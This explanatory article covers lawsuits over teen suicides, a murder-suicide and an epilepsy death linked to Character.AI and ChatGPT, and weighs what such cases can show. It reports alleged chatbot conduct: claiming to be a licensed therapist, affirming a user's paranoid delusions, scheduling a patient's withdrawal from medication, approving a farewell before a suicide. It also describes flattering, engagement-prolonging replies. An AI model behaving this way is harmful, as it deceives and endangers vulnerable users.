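Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI* reports her allegation that her son spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with a companion chatbot. Garcia told Congress that the platform had no way to protect him or alert an adult, and that the chatbot had presented itself as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist.

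Garcia also claimed that the relationship led Sewell to withdraw from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he began writing about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

The defendants argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects what an AI system writes. Judge Anne Conway declined in 2025 to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow the claim. The ruling let Garcia try to prove her case without deciding whether her allegations were true.

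In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google settled with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms are not public. Companies may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so a settlement doesn't establish whether they were at fault. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

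### Delusions, medication and the states' suits

Some of the other suits are about delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Lawyers for his estate allege that ChatGPT assured him he was not crazy, agreed that people he knew were trying to assassinate him and eventually convinced him that his mother was one of them. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that this suit could go ahead alongside a state suit on behalf of Adams's estate. The ruling did not address what caused the delusions.

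Four of the seven individuals and families who asked the California court to join the cases sued over a death, and the other three sued over harm to themselves.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products are safe. Because that accusation is about what OpenAI told the public, a state might win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

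### What clinicians can add

Lawyers choose which messages to quote in a complaint, while a clinician can see much more of the person's life, including earlier episodes of illness, drug use, lost sleep and what relatives noticed. A careful case report can therefore weaken some explanations other than the chatbot, for example by showing that a patient's delusion began only after weeks of conversation with it. But the report can't show what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot.

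Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her seizure medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up the schedule for stopping it, so the case involves medical advice rather than emotional support. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and that her neurologist would not have considered taking her off the drug. Doctors could therefore assess how she died and whether the plan was sound, but a medical examination can't establish whether she would have stopped the medication anyway.

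Researchers can look beyond single cases by searching patient records. They search the notes of everyone a hospital or clinic has treated for mentions of chatbots, and clinicians then judge whether the use seems to have helped, harmed or made no difference. Unlike a collection of case reports, such a search covers a known number of patients. It can also find people whom a chatbot seems to have helped.

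The count still depends on what patients mention and what clinicians write down. Most of the young people in the RAND survey who had asked a chatbot for advice had told nobody, and a record search would miss many like them. Psychiatric patients are also more seriously ill than the average chatbot user, so a rate found among them would not apply to the public. If clinicians follow the advice in JAMA Psychiatry and ask every patient about AI, their records will be more complete, and they may spot trouble sooner.

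### How a chatbot might deepen a crisis

In a memorandum filed with the Superior Court of California, the lawyers who asked for the California cases to be joined allege that the cases share a pattern. They blame ChatGPT's tendency to affirm users' feelings and prolong conversations, its humanlike manner, its memory for personal details, and its constant availability, which they say can supplant human relationships.

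A hypothetical case shows how these elements might combine. A man who suspects that his neighbours are watching him asks a chatbot about a car parked outside, and it treats his suspicion as reasonable. He comes back the next night with more "evidence". Because the chatbot has kept a record of the earlier conversation, it now responds as if somebody is watching him. After a few weeks he is spending hours a night on it. He has stopped raising the subject with his sister, who used to tell him it was nonsense, and he cancels a doctor's appointment because the chatbot seems to understand him better.

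The evidence is best for the first step, agreement, because experiments have found that flattering chatbots make people more certain of their opinions. GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Wan case, was criticized for being too agreeable. One of the law articles on these cases quotes the approving farewell that ChatGPT sent Zane Shamblin after he indicated that he was about to end his life. His parents are suing OpenAI.

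Still, making someone surer of an opinion is very different from making a healthy person delusional. A chatbot's agreement seems more likely to be dangerous for somebody who is already becoming ill. Even the lawyers for Soelberg's estate describe a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe". He had been through a divorce and struggled with alcohol.

Long conversations feature in the lawsuits, but there is less evidence on them because the trials mostly involved short sessions. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a flourishing life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes these exchanges led Mathias to think that a person of his character was bound to suffer. However, people may talk to a chatbot for hours because they are already in a crisis.

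The evidence that chatbots displace other help is mixed. Garcia alleges that her son, Sewell Setzer, withdrew from his family, and Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT told their daughter not to mention her plan to a doctor. Folk and Dunn's year-long study linked social use of chatbots to later isolation on only one of two measures. Some users would not have told anyone about their troubles anyway, so the chatbot did not replace other help for them. Other help does not always prevent a death either, as Setzer died even though his parents had hired a therapist for him.

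Researchers can test these steps separately, but they could not ethically test the whole sequence, because that would mean encouraging delusions in people at risk. Evidence for the full mechanism will have to come from experiments on individual steps, conversation logs and medical histories.

### What cases can and cannot establish

Good conversation logs provide a dated record of what the person and the chatbot wrote, which surveys lack. If the logs are authentic and complete, one case is enough to refute the claim that a chatbot would never encourage a delusion. A court must decide separately, on the evidence in each case, whether the encouragement changed what happened next, and the answer may differ even when the chatbot's replies were similar.

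Lawsuits can't show how often harm occurs, because a suit is filed only if someone is seriously harmed, a relative finds the conversations, and a lawyer takes the case. Many harms won't meet all three conditions. Publicity also brings in new plaintiffs, so the number of suits can rise even if the number of injuries doesn't.

Dividing the number of lawsuits by the number of users would not show how common harm is. In their memorandum, the plaintiffs' lawyers put ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million as of August 2025, so two dozen suits would be one for every 2.8 million users. The true rate of harm could be higher, since most injured people may never sue, or lower, since a court may find that ChatGPT was not to blame in some of the cases. Some plaintiffs, such as the Habib family from Lebanon, are also not among the users counted.

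An invented rate shows how differently the same facts can look. About 10% of US adults, or some 27 million people, use chatbots for emotional support. Suppose that this use causes a grave crisis in 1 in 10,000 of them:

27,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 2,700 people

A newspaper could accurately report seven new victims every day for a year even if 99.99% of users avoided this harm. The stories would show that chatbots had done terrible damage, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that a friend who confides in a chatbot is probably in danger.

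Suppose that another 1 in 10,000 of these users would have had the same kind of crisis without a chatbot. There would be 5,400 crises, and the chatbot would have caused half of them. Many of the case files would look alike, with a distressed person, a long series of conversations and replies that are painful to read afterwards. Working out how many crises the chatbot caused would require comparing the total with the number among similar people who did not use chatbots.

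The public record of individual cases leans towards harm, whatever the true balance is, because people don't sue when a chatbot helps them and a crisis that never happened has no medical record. A user who credits a chatbot with preventing a suicide may well be right, but neither that user nor a family that blames a chatbot for a death can observe what would have happened without it. The trials provide better evidence of benefit.

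### What companies and lawmakers changed

Character.AI announced new safety features for teenagers in December 2024, after two lawsuits. In autumn 2025 it said it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. Duffy reports that the company acknowledged questions about "how teens do, and should, interact with this new technology".

After its August 2025 post, OpenAI released the GPT-5 update meant to improve replies about suicide and self-harm. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan died. When her parents sued, an OpenAI spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said the company had discontinued the model she used. California's law on companion chatbots came after the Garcia and Raine suits.

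These changes make old cases a poor guide to current products. By the time Pew ran its survey in June 2026, the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine had used was more than a year out of date, and Character.AI had announced that users of Sewell Setzer's age would no longer be able to have the kind of conversation at issue in the Garcia case. If the new safeguards work, the risk may be lower than the cases suggest. But besides missing safeguards, the families' allegations concern the chatbots' memory, warmth and constant availability, which also attract people who want support.

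### Whether the news shaped opinion

News coverage may have made Americans more negative about using chatbots for mental health support, since few have seen anyone do so. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example (the availability heuristic), and a boy's death is easier to recall than thousands of routine conversations about exam nerves.

The timing is only weak evidence that the coverage raised concern about AI and mental health. Concern rose between June 2025 and spring 2026, and the Raines sued in between, but much else changed in those months, including how many people used chatbots.

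Public doubts also predate the cases. In December 2022, nearly two years before Garcia sued, most adults told Pew they would not want to use a chatbot for their own mental health. Coverage of the cases may have strengthened these doubts, or given people a reason to cite for a view they already held.

The June 2026 answers don't clearly show an effect of the coverage either. "Hurt" led by about the same margin on depression and loneliness. If stories about suicide had driven opinion, one might expect a larger lead on depression, the problem most closely tied to suicide. This is a weak test, because the Garcia case involved what sounded like a lonely attachment to a companion chatbot and could have affected answers on both.

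Neither Pew nor YouGov tested the influence of news. Pew's data can't be used to compare people who knew of the Raine case with people who didn't. That comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, since people already worried about AI may pay more attention to such stories.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a death linked to a chatbot, about someone who credits a chatbot with helping them, or about something unrelated, and then ask them Pew's question. Differences between the groups would show how much one article can change opinions, but not how a year of headlines had already affected the participants.
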